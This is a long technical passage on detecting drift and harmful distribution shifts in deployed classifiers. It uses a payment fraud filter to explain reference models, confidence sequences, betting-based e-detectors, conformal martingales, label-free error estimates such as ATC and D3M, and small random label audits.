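What a reference model can show depends on the baseline chosen. The original model, as tested before release, shows how much conditions have changed since then. The previous version, such as yesterday's copy of the live model, shows whether recent updates helped or did damage. *Distributionally Robust Group Backwards Compatibility* (2021) uses the previous version to check whether an update has made predictions worse for particular groups. Comparing with the previous version misses a slow decline over many updates, each of which looks acceptable. A fixed target, such as an error rate of at most 12%, doesn't change as the learner updates, but it can't reveal drift that the learner has adapted to.

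Page–Hinkley uses the running average of the live model's own errors as its baseline. This average rises after a drift, so later errors count for less, and the test never detects a change that is gradual enough.

An original model that is never updated can become too inaccurate to serve as a reference. The comparison by Gower-Winter and colleagues included a random forest trained only on the first 100 items of each stream. On the Rialto data, which have ten classes, its accuracy was 14.2%, compared with 81.3% for a forest refitted on all past data and 10.0% for always predicting the most common class. A reference model this inaccurate is useless for detecting new drifts, because its accuracy can hardly fall further. On the Luxembourg data, however, the old forest still reached 91.0%, against 94.3% for the refitted one. Training on 100 items is an extreme case, but these results show that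 how long a reference model stays useful depends on the stream and can't be fixed in advance.

For the fraud filter, the problem begins after the first drift. The original model's error rate is now permanently 30%, so an alarm on it would never stop. If the fraudsters then replace the new scam with another that the original model also misses, its error rate won't change.

Renewing the reference model frequently brings masking back. Suppose the team copies the live model every 1,000 payments and restarts the CUSUM each time. An abrupt change to 30% error takes about 60 payments to trigger an alarm, so about 6% of such changes will come too close to the next renewal to trigger one. Keeping the old copy in service for a few hundred payments after each renewal solves this problem, but it does not help detect slow drift. If a year of gradual change would raise a frozen model's error from 10% to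 30%, a day-old copy's error would be only about 0.05 percentage points above the live model's, far too little to detect.

*DriftSurf* (2020) renews its models partly in response to evidence of drift. When it detects a possible drift, it starts a new model, trains it alongside the existing one for a set number of steps and keeps whichever performed better over that period. It also starts a new model whenever it returns to normal operation, in case drift during the trial spoiled the comparison. This keeps the system accurate, but the team still loses its long-term record if it discards the old model.

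A fraud team can keep several reference models of different ages, for example from yesterday, last quarter and the original release. The newest is best for detecting damage from recent updates, and the middle one for detecting drift that takes weeks. The original remains useful until its error rate approaches that of guessing, after which the team should stop using it for alarms but keep it for investigations. Each additional model needs its own false-alarm allowance, and the team has to store its predictions until the labels arrive.

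## Testing whether the error rate has passed an agreed limit

A fraud team rarely needs to detect every change, but it does need to know whether its filter has become worse than it is willing to accept. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give a formal test for this. The team chooses a loss and a tolerance, and a shift counts as harmful only if it raises the risk above its original level by more than the tolerance.

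If the filter's original error rate is 10% and the tolerance is five percentage points, the limit is 15%. Drift that raises the error rate to 13% should not trigger an alarm, however different the payments look. The team can also set a relative limit, such as 1.5 times the original error rate, or a fixed limit of 15%.

### Why repeated checks need a different kind of interval

Computing an ordinary confidence interval after every label, and raising an alarm when its lower bound passes the limit, gives too many false alarms. Like DDM's limits, an ordinary 90% lower bound has its stated 10% chance of error only for a single check. If the true error rate is exactly at the limit, checking four times, after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 payments, gives about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. If the team never stops checking, a false alarm is certain eventually.

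Podkopaev and Ramdas show the effect in a simulation with 1,000 sequences of 1,000 items each. The ordinary bound failed about 10% of the time at any single sample size, as it should. But when they recomputed it along each sequence, the share of sequences in which it had failed at least once quickly rose above 10%. Oda tried repeated intervals on drifts right at the alarm threshold. The intervals gave a firm verdict in 63% of runs, but these verdicts were no better than chance, splitting almost evenly between the two possible answers.

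Dividing the permitted 10% among the looks, for example by giving the i-th look a share proportional to 1/i², makes the method valid again. However, this correction ignores how much data successive looks have in common, so the resulting bound is much lower than it needs to be.

A confidence sequence solves the problem directly. It is a series of bounds L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, with

P(Lₜ ≤ true risk for every t at once) ≥ 1 − δ.

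The team can look as often as it likes and stop whenever it likes, and the chance that any of the bounds is ever too high is still at most δ. For losses between 0 and 1, one simple confidence sequence takes the average loss after t items and subtracts

ln(1/δ)/(λt) + λ/8,

where λ is any positive number chosen in advance. The table compares this margin, for δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.155, with the margin of an ordinary bound of the same type (Hoeffding's).

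| Items | Ordinary bound, one look | Confidence sequence, any number of looks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 12.2 points | 21.3 points |
| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 2.1 points |

This λ suits samples of about 1,000 items, where checking the data any number of times carries no penalty, though it does at other sample sizes. Better sequences vary λ over time and also use the variance of the losses.

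### Betting against the limit

Some of the tightest confidence sequences come from an imaginary game. A sceptic starts with €1 and bets that the filter's error rate is above 15%. After each payment, the sceptic's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ × (Z − 0.15),

where Z is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a right answer, and λ now sets the size of the stake. With λ = 1, a mistake multiplies the wealth by 1.85 and a right answer by 0.85. At an error rate of exactly 15%, the average factor is 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1, so the game is fair. At any lower error rate, the sceptic loses on average.

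If the next five answers are right, wrong, right, right and wrong, the wealth goes from €1 to €0.85, €1.57, €1.34, €1.14 and €2.10. A result that Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that a player who starts with €1 in a fair or unfavourable game has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching €20. Raising the alarm at €20 therefore carries at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the game lasts. If the error rate is 30% from the start, the wealth takes about 42 payments to reach €20.

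The wealth is an e-process, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 no matter when the team decides to stop, as long as the risk stays within the limit. The team can build a confidence sequence by imagining a separate sceptic for every possible limit. The lower bound at time t is the lowest limit whose sceptic has not yet reached €20.

### The test and its guarantee

Podkopaev and Ramdas combine two bounds. Before deployment, the team uses a labelled sample to compute an upper bound U on the original risk. Once the model is in use, the team computes a lower bound Lₜ on the running risk, which is the average of the expected losses on all items from the first to the t-th. The test raises an alarm when

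Lₜ > U + tolerance.

A false alarm can happen only if Lₜ is too high at some point or U is too low. If the team allows each bound a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

The guarantee holds for any model and any kind of shift, under three conditions. The loss must have a known maximum, which rules out the logarithmic loss, because a single confident mistake can make it arbitrarily large. The items must be independent, although their distribution may keep changing. The labels must arrive, although they may arrive late or in batches. The simple betting bound assumes the same expected loss for every item, so it does not apply when the distribution keeps changing. In that case, Podkopaev and Ramdas use the conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein bound, which allows the expected loss to vary.

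The experiments applied the test to a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Of the image distortions applied, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently caused an alarm, although this is arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. Five separately trained networks gave the same result. On a second set of images, covered with three densities of artificial fog, only the densest fog consistently caused an alarm. These results support the main claim, that the test can avoid raising alarms over visible but harmless changes. But the images were distorted from the first item onward, so the experiments don't show how the test behaves after a long period of good performance.

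### A model that changes at every step

The original test assumes a fixed model. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extend it to a model that updates itself on each batch of inputs. Each loss in the running average now comes from the version that was in use at the time:

running risk = (1/t) × Σ E[loss of version k on item k | everything before item k].

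The condition after the vertical bar is necessary because the current version depends on earlier data, so its losses depend on that data too. Given the past, the expected loss on the next item is a fixed number, and the empirical-Bernstein bound needs only these conditional expectations. The same reasoning applies to a fraud filter that learns from labels, as long as it makes each prediction before learning from that payment's label.

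Schirmer and colleagues tested the labelled version on four streams of images with several adaptation methods. It raised an alarm when the risk passed the limit and raised no false alarms. They had allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm, which is generous for a team that would have to take its model offline each time. (Their main contribution is a version that works without labels, which the next section covers.)

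Like the prequential error, the extended test measures the average quality of the predictions that users received. Suppose the fraud filter makes 20 extra mistakes before it recovers from a drift. Over 10,000 payments, these mistakes add 0.2 percentage points to the running risk, and the test raises no alarm because the risk is still within the agreed limit.

### How a long good record delays the alarm

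The same averaging is the test's main weakness. Suppose the filter has handled 10,000 payments at 10% error when its error rate jumps to 30%. After n more payments, the expected running average is

(1,000 + 0.3n) / (10,000 + n),

which passes 15% only when n exceeds 3,333. By then the filter has made about 667 more mistakes than it would have made at its old error rate. The delay grows in proportion to the length of the good record, so after 100,000 good payments it would be 33,333. If the error rate rose only to 16%, which is still over the limit, the average would need 50,000 payments to pass 15% after a record of 10,000.

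These figures leave out the statistical margins. In one simulation with 1,000 labelled items, Podkopaev and Ramdas's upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured risk. A similar margin would raise the fraud filter's alarm line from 15% to 17.5% and lengthen the delay from 3,333 payments to 6,000. The margin on the running average would probably add another thousand payments or so.

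This does not contradict the guarantee, which limits false alarms but not delay. The running risk is below 15% for those 3,333 payments, but last month's good service does not help the customers affected today.

The problem is even worse for a sceptic with a fixed stake. At 10% error, the sceptic's wealth shrinks by about 8% per payment, so after 10,000 payments it is around 10⁻³⁶⁸ euros. After the error rate jumps to 30%, the sceptic would need about 12,000 payments to reach €20. A smaller stake reduces the losses but also slows the recovery.

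### Windows and restarts

The simplest remedy is to use a window, such as the last 1,000 payments. The expected average then passes 15% after 250 payments at the new error rate. But repeating the test daily at the 5% level would cause a false alarm about every 20 days if the true error rate stayed exactly at the limit. A window also discards the evidence needed to detect a small excess. In 1,000 payments, chance alone typically moves the measured error rate by more than a percentage point, so the team can hardly tell 16% from 15%.

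Restarting the test keeps more of the evidence. Podkopaev and Ramdas, following Lorden, suggest starting a new test at every item and raising an alarm as soon as any of the tests does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, the mean number of items before a false alarm is at least 1/δ.

With betting, the team can run all these tests together using a single number. It gives the sceptics €1 of new money before each payment:

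new total = (old total + 1) × factor for this payment.

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. After t payments, the team has put in t euros. Since fair or unfavourable bets cannot increase money on average, the expected total at any stopping time is at most the expected number of payments by then. A quantity with this property is called an e-detector. If the alarm is raised when the total reaches €10,000, the mean wait for a false alarm is therefore at least 10,000 payments.

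The good record before the change now barely delays detection, because a sceptic who starts on the day of the change has lost nothing. When the error rate jumps to 30%, a stake of λ = 1 reaches €10,000 within about 130 payments. CUSUM needed 60, but it was testing against 10% and was given both error rates. The best stake depends on the new error rate, which the team doesn't know, so *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* spreads the money over many stakes. A small excess over the limit still takes a long time to detect. If the error rate rises to 16%, even the best stake would need about 24,000 payments.

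In return, the team gives up the guarantee that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the filter's error rate stays exactly at the limit for long enough, the monitor will raise one. Schirmer and colleagues suggest accepting this weaker guarantee where late alarms do more harm than false ones.

A bad detector can also meet a guarantee about the mean wait before a false alarm. One that raises an alarm immediately half the time and otherwise waits 20,000 payments has a mean wait of about 10,000. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore adds limits on the chance of a false alarm by fixed times. For the e-detectors in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026), the chance of a false alarm within m items is at most m divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 1,000,000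 and 1,000 payments a day, that chance is at most 3% over the first 30 days. The higher threshold delays the alarm for a jump in the error rate to 30% by only about 65 payments.

*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee on the mean wait for a false alarm applies only from the moment the detector starts. A rule that always raises an alarm at payment 10,000 has a mean wait of 10,000 payments, but a team that has already run it for 9,999 will get an alarm on the next payment whether or not anything has changed. The paper's stricter criterion requires the mean remaining wait to stay above a minimum however long the detector has already run.

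Oda describes a compromise in which the monitor restarts at widely spaced times, each perhaps twice as late as the one before. It divides the permitted false-alarm probability among all the restarts, so the lifetime limit on false alarms still holds. With restarts at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 payments, the latest test includes only 2,000 good payments when the change comes at 10,000. Its running average passes 15% after 667 more payments, compared with 3,333 without restarts. However, each later restart gets a smaller share of the probability and so needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm. The size of the added delay from valid betting tests is uncertain, because Oda gives it as 20% in one place and elsewhere reports 1.8 to 2.6 times the delay on clear drifts.

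Restarts don't prevent masking. By the same average-path calculation as for CUSUM, the total will not reach €10,000 if the filter recovers exponentially from 30% error with a recovery constant τ below about 475 payments. At that value of τ, the drift causes about 95 extra mistakes and keeps the error rate above the limit for about 660 payments.

### Conformal tests and the decision to retrain

Betting can also test whether the data have changed at all. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that bets against exchangeability, the assumption that every order of the items is equally likely. The method gives each item a score, such as the true value minus the predicted one, and ranks that score among all the scores so far. The rank, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is called a conformal p-value. As long as the data are exchangeable, every p-value between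 0 and 1 is equally likely, whichever model made the predictions.

The bettor divides €1 equally into three pots, bets the first on low p-values and the second on high p-values, and does not bet the third. A p-value of p multiplies the pots by 1.5 − p, 0.5 + p and 1, respectively. If the first p-value is 0.1, the factors are 1.4, 0.6 and 1, so the total is still €1, but the first pot now holds €0.47. If the next p-value is 0.2, the first pot grows by 30% and the total rises to €1.08. More low p-values would make the total grow faster and faster. The total is a conformal test martingale, so Ville's result applies again. With an alarm at €100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

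Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then gave them red ones. The median delay depended heavily on the score:

| Score | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True value minus prediction | 55 | 70 | 156 |
| Size of the error, ignoring its sign | 88 | 222 | 720 |

A score that measured only how far each wine was from the training data raised an alarm after 29 wines, the fastest in the experiment. Because the score didn't use the labels, the alarm gave no information about whether the predictions had become worse.

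Podkopaev and Ramdas make the same criticism with simulated data. Conformal martingales behaved similarly during slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift, and sharp changes were the only ones they detected consistently. After a while, data from the new distribution can also stop looking unusual, so the evidence of a change stops growing. Some of their examples put the method at a disadvantage because the change came at the start or after only 100 items, whereas Vovk and colleagues first ran their martingales on about 1,000 items from the original distribution.

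Conformal martingales also shrink while nothing changes. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, the median value after a million items without a change was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. They therefore add restarts in two retraining schedules, one variable and one fixed. The variable schedule uses the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with a threshold equal to the model's intended lifetime. With a threshold of one million, a single Shiryaev–Roberts statistic took 1.125 million items on average to raise an alarm, but a quarter of the alarms came before 320,000 items. The fixed schedule suits teams that must plan their retraining. It uses a CUSUM threshold, set by simulation, that keeps the chance of a false alarm before the scheduled date to at most 3%.

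In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to make conformal tests ignore mild shifts. Their example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No alarm is needed if the patients become somewhat younger, as long as young patients are common in the training data and easy to predict. An alarm is needed if the patients are much older than any in the training data, or if a new microbe makes children unusually ill.

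WATCH runs two martingales. The first monitors only the inputs, and when it detects a shift, WATCH starts to reweight the earlier items. If large payments become twice as common, for example, each earlier large payment gets twice the weight of a small one in the ranking, so the extra large payments no longer count as unusual. The second martingale bets on these weighted ranks and raises the alarm. If the alarm comes when the inputs haven't shifted, WATCH diagnoses a change in p(y|x). If the inputs have shifted too far for reweighting to correct, it diagnoses an extreme input shift.

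"Harmful" here means that the monitor could not adapt to the shift, whether or not the error rate passed the agreed limit. A new scam that raises the fraud filter's error rate from 10% to 12% could set off WATCH even though the team had agreed to accept 15%. The method also depends on good estimates of the weights. In Oda's re-implementation, two of five unchanging streams caused false alarms at every threshold tried, up to 10,000, which Oda attributes to unstable weights. Five streams are too few to judge WATCH, but the result is a reason for a team to test the weights on its own data.

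## Estimating error when labels are late or missing

If labels take 30 days to arrive, any test of the fraud filter's error rate runs 30 days behind. Many teams would therefore like to estimate the current error rate from the payments and filter outputs they already have. Several methods do this, and some work well on benchmarks, but each depends on an assumption that nobody can check without labels.

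### Two worlds with the same payments

In the earlier example of real drift, a new scam raised the filter's error rate from 10% to 30% without changing the mix of payments. The filter therefore gives the same answers with the same confidence before and after the scam, so any error estimate calculated without labels must also stay the same. An estimate of 10% would be 20 points too low after the scam, and an estimate of 20% would be off by 10 points both before and after.

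Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if we know the old distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs exactly, we can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new distribution only if some assumption about the shift fully determines the new p(y|x). Collecting more unlabelled data doesn't remove the need for such an assumption.

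Either of two common assumptions is enough to determine the error rate, but they can give very different answers. Suppose a simple filter flags every payment with the pattern from the earlier label-shift example, which occurs in 20% of fraudulent payments and 2% of genuine ones. If 10% of payments are fraudulent, the pattern appears in 3.8% of all payments and the filter's error rate is 9.8%. Now suppose the share of payments with the pattern doubles to 7.6%.

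- If p(y|x) has stayed the same (virtual drift, which many papers call covariate shift), the error rate is now 11.3%.
- If fraud has become more common but fraudulent and genuine payments each look the same as before (label shift), 31% of payments must now be fraudulent, and the error rate is 26.3%.

The unlabelled payments fit both explanations equally well. A team may have good reason to prefer one, since a fraud rate of 31% would be extraordinary, but that reason comes from outside the data.

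### Estimates from the model's confidence

A classifier's confidence in a prediction is the probability it gives to its top class. The simplest estimate of the error rate is one minus the average confidence, so an average confidence of 90% gives an estimated error rate of 10%. This assumes that the model is calibrated on the new data, meaning that, for example, it is right on 90% of the items it classifies with 90% confidence. Neural networks that are calibrated on old data often become miscalibrated when the data shift. Another estimate, the difference of confidences, takes the error rate on old labelled data and adds the drop in average confidence from the old data to the new. It assumes that confidence and accuracy fall by equal amounts.

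Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, or ATC:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled items from the old distribution. Suppose it is 10%.
2. Find the threshold that 10% of those items fall below. Suppose it is a confidence of 0.70.
3. Run the model on new, unlabelled items. The share with confidence below 0.70 is the estimated error rate.

ATC assumes only that, after the shift, the share of items below the threshold still equals the share the model gets wrong. They don't have to be the same items.

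The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy on some of the paper's data sets. Disagreement between two models is a different kind of estimate, explained below. ATC here uses entropy instead of top-class confidence, and all the models were first calibrated on old data.

| Data and shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Two-model disagreement | ATC |
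| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet photographs, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews, natural shifts | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| LIVING-17, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| LIVING-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC did best in every row, but its errors were much larger in the last one, where the test images come from subgroups of the training classes that the model has never seen. On a similar data set of non-living things, ATC's estimate was off by 18 points. These results probably matter most to a fraud team, because a new scam is a new subgroup of fraud.

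The example below shows how confident mistakes make all three confidence-based methods fail. The filter handles 1,000 payments. It is 94% confident about 900 of them and gets 54 wrong, and 54% confident about the other 100 and gets 46 wrong. It makes 100 mistakes in total and its average confidence is 90%, so it is perfectly calibrated and all three methods correctly estimate a 10% error rate. Fraudsters then learn to copy ordinary customers' habits and send another 286 payments, all fraudulent, and the filter passes each as genuine with 99% confidence.

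The true error rate has tripled to 30% (386 of 1,286 payments), but all three estimates have fallen. Average confidence has risen to 92%, so the first two methods estimate an error rate of 8%. Only 100 of the 1,286 payments fall below the ATC threshold, so ATC estimates 7.8%.

Mistakes like these occur in real systems. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) used hand-written rules to find high-confidence errors that a monitor based on uncertainty would miss. One rule flags an object in a video that rapidly changes class. A fraud team could write a similar rule to flag near-identical payments from the same card when the model classifies one as fraud and the other as legitimate. Such rules don't need true labels either, but they only find the kinds of mistake that someone anticipated.

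### Disagreement between models

A team can also train two models on the same data with different random settings and use the share of new items on which they disagree as the estimated error rate. This assumes that the models disagree as often as a single model is wrong. The assumption fails if both make the same mistakes. For example, two fraud filters trained on the same old payments could easily both pass a new scam. In the Amazon reviews test, the estimate was off by 18 points.

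Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, use disagreement to raise an alarm and don't try to estimate the error rate. Their method, D3M, needs only one network. Its last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each class, from which the monitor can draw many alternative sets of predictions. The procedure after training is as follows:

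1. Take a random batch of, say, 50 unlabelled items from the old distribution. Draw many alternative sets of predictions for them, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the main predictions.
2. Repeat this for many batches to learn the normal range of that maximum.
3. In service, compute the same maximum for 50 new items, and raise an alarm if it is at least as high as the 90% point of the recorded values.

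The maximum comes from the plausible alternative model whose predictions differ most from the model's own. D3M assumes that the predictions of such alternatives differ more than usual on data where the model has become worse, and no more than usual on data where it hasn't.

With batches of 50 and a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, D3M detected 99% of harmful shifts on tissue images from other hospitals, 74% on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, and 69% on heart-disease records. With batches of ten, it detected 89%, 40% and 38%, respectively. The heart-disease results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at a batch size of 50. A more ordinary test, which trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, detected 98% of the heart-disease shifts but only 4% of those in CIFAR-10.

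All the shifts in those three tests were harmful, so the tests don't show whether D3M ignores harmless ones. Better evidence comes from a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die within 14 days. Nguyen and colleagues trained it on records from before 2018. Its performance hardly fell in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data that mixed in other age groups. Performance fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives.

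The false-alarm rate applies to each batch, so with daily batches the team would get a false alarm about every ten days. The normal range also holds only for one fixed model, so the team would have to recalibrate it after each update to an adaptive filter.

### A student that imitates the learner

*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) trains a second model to predict the first one's answers. The main model, called the teacher, learns from labelled data. The second, called the student, learns from the same items, but with the teacher's predictions in place of the true labels. In service, both models receive each new payment, and the monitor records a 1 if their predictions differ and a 0 if they agree. An ordinary detector such as Page–Hinkley then uses these numbers in place of the teacher's errors. For example, if the two models normally differ on 2% of payments and now differ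 on 8%, the detector raises an alarm.

The method assumes that drift disturbs the agreement between student and teacher. This is reasonable when the new payments are unlike the old ones, because the student was not trained to imitate the teacher on such payments. Both models take only x as input, so as long as neither is updated, how often they disagree depends only on p(x). Changes in p(y|x) therefore cannot disturb the agreement unless the inputs change as well, although the STUDD paper suggests that they may. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge in their later benchmark that detecting real drift typically requires labels, and STUDD scored poorly on label swaps in that benchmark.

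STUDD is also harder to use when the teacher keeps learning. If the student stays fixed, their predictions will diverge even if the data distribution doesn't change. If the student keeps learning from the teacher, it may copy the teacher's new faults. A team could avoid both problems by running STUDD on a frozen reference model and its student, but it would then be monitoring only the inputs.

### A lower bound on the error rate

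A team can tell that the error rate has passed its limit from a good lower bound, without an exact estimate. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* to adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to unlabelled data. They train a second model, called an error estimator, to predict the first model's loss on each item. An item is a suspect if its predicted loss is above a threshold. The team chooses the threshold on labelled data to catch as many real mistakes as possible while no more than, say, 20% of suspects are false alarms.

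With a 0-or-1 loss, the reasoning is

error rate ≥ share of items that are suspect and wrong
= share that are suspect − share that are suspect but right.

Without labels, the monitor can measure the first share but not the second. Amoukou and colleagues assume that, on average over the stream so far, the second share is no higher than it was on the old labelled data.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 old payments were suspects, and that the filter had got 8 of those wrong and 2 right. It had also got 2 other payments wrong, which the threshold missed. If 25 of every 100 payments are now suspects, the error rate must be at least 25 − 2 = 23%, provided the assumption holds. A confidence sequence then allows for sampling error.

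The error estimator can be quite weak. In tests on four tabular data sets, it explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the losses. Amoukou and colleagues created thousands of shifts by leaving most members of a subgroup out of the training data and then bringing them back. Their method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which puts the predicted losses directly into the original test, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. This comparison is not quite fair, because they judged each version against a different counterpart that used true labels. Among the same 7,273 shifts, one counterpart found 2,971 harmful and the other 1,218.

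The results on natural shifts were weaker. Using US census data, they trained a model on one state in 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The simpler version detected 1%. They counted even a small rise in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts probably mattered little.

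The guarantee covers only false alarms. The share of suspects is the same in the two worlds at the start of this section, so the bound stays at or below 10% in both. The bound is valid, but in the second world it doesn't help the team discover that the error rate is 30%.

### Monitoring a model that adapts without labels

Schirmer and colleagues extend the lower bound to test-time adaptation. They replace the error estimator with a loss proxy that the model already provides,

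u = 1 − (probability of the top class).

A payment that the filter labels genuine with 94% confidence has u = 0.06. The proxy doesn't have to be calibrated. It only has to be higher, for the most part, on mistakes than on correct answers. An item is a suspect if u is above a threshold λ, and the bound for the 0-or-1 loss is

running risk ≥ (average share of suspects so far) − (share of old labelled items that were suspect but right).

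The bound holds under a weaker assumption than the one in Amoukou and colleagues' paper. Call a correct answer that is suspect a false positive, and a mistake that is not suspect a false negative. On average over the stream, the assumption is that

false positives ≤ old false positives + false negatives.

Suppose again that 2% of the old payments were false positives and that 25% of payments are now suspects. Of all current payments, 10% are false positives, 15% are suspects that the filter got wrong, and 9% are false negatives. The rise in false positives from 2% to 10% breaks Amoukou and colleagues' assumption, but 10% is less than 2% + 9%, so the weaker assumption holds. The true error rate is 15% + 9% = 24%, just above the bound of 23%.

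For this loss, the weaker assumption is equivalent to the bound, because the error rate always equals suspects minus false positives plus false negatives. No assumption weaker than this one could therefore justify the bound, and checking the assumption means checking whether the true error rate is above the bound, which requires labels.

The threshold λ has to change as the model adapts. TENT's updates raise the model's confidence, so with a fixed λ the monitor would find fewer and fewer suspected mistakes. Schirmer and colleagues therefore run each updated model on 1,000 labelled items from the original distribution and choose the λ that best separates its mistakes from its correct answers, as measured by F1. This adds computation at every step. Using only 100 labelled items made little difference, apart from a slight delay when the shift was gradual.

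### Results on adapting image models

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with four adaptation methods. TENT, SAR and SHOT adjust a network's normalisation layers, while CoTTA adjusts all of the network's parameters. They set the tolerance at five percentage points above the original error rate.

| Stream | True running error | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet photographs, no shift | Within the limit | None |
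| ImageNet-C, the most severe level of random noise | Far above the limit | In fewer than 25 steps with every method |
| Yearbook portraits, trained on 1930–1969 and tested on 1970–2013 | Above the limit | Yes, with every method |
| FMoW-Time satellite images, trained on 2002–2014 and tested on 2015–2017 | Rising but within the limit | None |

A step on ImageNet-C is a batch of 32 images, so the alarms came within 800 images. When the noise increased gradually, the unlabelled monitor raised its alarm only slightly later than a version with all the labels. Afterwards, Schirmer and colleagues used the true labels to check the assumption. For the adapted models, it held in most steps, with small violations early in some streams. On the most severe noise, it failed throughout for an unadapted model, whose threshold never changes because the model doesn't.

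They also applied Amoukou and colleagues' bound to the adapting models. It raised a false alarm on unshifted ImageNet with CoTTA and missed the most severe noise for three of the five models. This is good evidence that the older bound doesn't transfer to adaptive models, which it wasn't designed for. It is weaker evidence about Amoukou and colleagues' full method, because the comparison used the same uncertainty proxy for both bounds instead of a trained error estimator.

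In another test, they made a model collapse on purpose by running TENT with a very high learning rate on mildly noisy images. After a few steps the model gave every image the same class, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards, even with the tolerance set at 20 points. The monitor relies on the broken model's outputs, so it was not obvious that this would work. It probably worked because a collapsed model also gets nearly all the labelled items wrong, so the best threshold becomes one that marks nearly every item as suspect.

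The same reasoning suggests that the monitor would miss a familiar kind of payment becoming fraudulent, because it is recalibrated on old items, where such payments are still labelled "genuine". Recalibration can reveal that an update has damaged the model, because a damaged model does badly on old items too. All the tests used images, where real drift is probably less common than in payments.

The proxy failed for T3A and STAD, two methods that adapt only the network's last layer. Both rescale that layer at every step, so early on the model is about equally uncertain about every image. The bound became so loose that the monitor missed severe corruption. Schirmer and colleagues fixed this by using the distance from each image to the nearest class prototype, a stored point that represents a typical member of the class, as the proxy instead. A team with a new adaptation method would need some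 labelled data from the shifted stream to find out which proxy works.

### What a few fresh labels buy

A team can pick a few payments at random each day and get their labels immediately, for example by calling the cardholders, instead of waiting 30 days for every label. The team can then use this random sample to estimate the current filter's error rate without assuming anything about the type of drift.

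To tell an error rate of p₀ from a higher rate p₁, with a 5% chance of a mistake in either direction, the team needs about

n = 1.645² × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

labels. For a filter with a normal error rate of 10%:

| New error rate | Labels needed |
| --- | --- |
| 30% | 39 |
| 20% | 133 |
| 15% | 467 |
| 12% | 2,642 |

In the fraud example, about 40 labels are enough to detect the main change, which no amount of unlabelled data could reveal. If the team raises an alarm at eight or more mistakes in 40, the exact chance of a false alarm is 4.2%, and the chance of detecting a 30% error rate is 94.5%.

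The sample must be random, because checking only flagged or uncertain payments would miss the frauds that the filter passes with 99% confidence.

Daily audits of this kind would also cause a false alarm about every 24 days, so a team that audits continuously should use a sequential test. The restarting bet against a 15% limit, with an alarm at €10,000, needs about 130 labels to detect a 30% error rate. At 40 labels a day, detection takes just over three days, compared with more than 30 days if the team waits for the ordinary labels. False alarms would be at least 250 days apart on average.

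Prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of labels needed by using a loss proxy, even if the proxy is inaccurate. The team averages the proxy over all payments, then uses the audited ones to measure how far off it is. Suppose the proxy gives an error rate of 8% both for all the day's payments and for the 40 audited ones, but the model was wrong on 12 of those 40, or 30%. The correction is 30 − 8 = 22 points, so the estimate is 8 + 22 = 30%. If the proxy is a yes-or-no guess that is right for about 97% of payments, the team needs about a third as many labels for the same precision. If a new scam makes the proxy worse, it reduces the number of labels needed by less, but the estimate is still right on average.

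*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) reports a saving of about this size in tests before release. The method needed an average of 896 true labels, compared with 3,045 when testers used only true labels. An approach that used an uncertainty score to decide when to ask for a true label needed 3,297, so it saved none.

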